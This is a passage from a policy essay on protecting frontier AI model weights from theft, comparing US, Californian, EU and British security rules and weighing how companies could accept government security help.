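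Congress has taken one step towards the second of RAND's options. In the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, it told the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys, and to apply it through contracts. Developers can avoid these standards by giving up military work, and how strict the standards are will depend on how much the Pentagon wants the models.

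California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. It sets no minimum security standard, so a company can comply by accurately describing modest protections. The law's future is uncertain because the new federal task force has absorbed an earlier one that the Justice Department created to challenge state AI laws in court.

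The European Union goes further on paper. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice tells companies how to comply. Companies choose which attackers they intend to stop, but the list must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors". A company could hardly claim not to expect attacks from foreign intelligence services, but the code doesn't say how well its defences must work against them. The duty applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so it may not cover a model kept for the company's own research.

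European institutions can offer little secret intelligence in return, because national security remains the responsibility of the member states. Britain can offer more and demands less. Its National Cyber Security Centre is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and its National Protective Security Authority, part of the security service MI5, advises companies on buildings, staff and foreign investors. Britain also classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024 and published a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity in January 2025. British help matters most for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. British agencies have no say over most frontier developers, whose weights and staff are mainly in the United States.

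### What the companies would risk

A company that asks for help has to reveal its weaknesses, perhaps to people who want other things from it. According to Eastern Eye, for example, the Super Intelligence Force includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate AI companies, and the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, whose department buys their models. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department. An official who knows that a company's vetting is poor could mention it during an argument over price or how the military may use a model.

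Two precedents suggest how to reduce the risk that a government helping AI developers with security will use what it learns against them. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs between new agencies in 1974. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said that it won't share what a hacked organisation tells it with the data-protection regulator without first asking for the organisation's consent. A US law could similarly bar the agency that advises AI developers from sharing their weaknesses with officials who negotiate contracts or bring enforcement cases.

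*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on unpublished safety measures, while the companies pitched ideas that would protect their federal contracts. Lawmakers attacked the approach as "ad-hoc". Details of a company's defences should stay secret, but the public can safely know what the company has promised, which agency checks it and what the government has promised in return.

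Foreign customers may leave a company that seems too close to US intelligence. In 2014, after leaked documents indicated that the NSA had intercepted and tampered with network equipment bound for foreign buyers, the chief executive of the equipment maker Cisco warned President Obama that such conduct would undermine trust in American technology. Employees who aren't US citizens have a more immediate problem, because most of them will lose access to a company's best research if it moves into rooms that only cleared staff may enter.

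The June 2026 order against foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is good evidence of how suddenly a government can cut off a company's foreign staff and customers. It is only weak evidence that accepting government security help makes this more likely, because the order did not result from Anthropic accepting such help, and refusing help would not have prevented it. A developer negotiating over help could still ask for something in return, such as a notice period before any such order and an exemption for foreign employees whom the government has already vetted.

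Rules that assume a large security department are hardest on small companies. Mitch and colleagues found that many firms with fewer than 50 employees see the rules on classified information and defence cybersecurity as a serious barrier to government work, and some avoid it altogether. A proposed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would spare such firms at first, because few can afford a training run of that size. But the same proposal would make developers of far smaller models register and meet basic standards, and these requirements would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service.

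The threshold would also become outdated quickly. If better methods keep halving the computation needed for a given ability every eight months or so, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. The regulator would then have to lower the threshold and include smaller companies, or exempt models as capable as those it now considers high-risk. Lending small developers a secure, publicly funded facility might be cheaper than making each one build its own.

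Political pressure can come from either party. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities in Congress will investigate what AI companies did over the previous two years, while the companies still need President Trump for government contracts. A security programme that depends on one administration's goodwill could end or change direction after an election. Companies would be safer with a programme established by its own law, with its own budget and a director whom a president can't easily dismiss.

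### Finding the lightest form that works

The accord could serve as an inexpensive first test of whether voluntary standards are enough for SL3. NIST or RAND could publish a standard for that level, and the outside auditor that each company has promised could check compliance by a fixed date, such as the end of 2027. The auditors would have to test the defences as well as read the documents. If every signatory passed, voluntary standards would be enough for SL3, and the government could concentrate on SL4.

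If some companies failed, the reasons would show which kind of help to try next. A company that needs a product nobody sells, such as an accelerator that blocks access from its host computer, would need public research money or a joint order to chipmakers. A company that had the means to meet the standard but spent them elsewhere would need a legal duty to meet it. If a company met the whole standard and a test team with secret intelligence still reached the weights, it would need closer help from government agencies.

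The pilot that Rosen and Covino propose could provide the missing cost figures. If running a model at SL4 costs 5 per cent more, companies might accept a voluntary rule. If it costs twice as much, a company that complied would lose customers to one that didn't, and only a law or a subsidy could sustain the rule. The pilot should also record how many foreign researchers lost access and whether any customers left, since companies now have to guess at both.

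Congress could prepare for the test going badly by passing a law whose security duties begin only if a developer misses the deadline. The standard would already be written and the inspectors already hired. The electricity industry had a voluntary system for more than 30 years before a huge blackout led Congress to make it binding. A theft of model weights might never become public, so legislators may not get such a clear signal.
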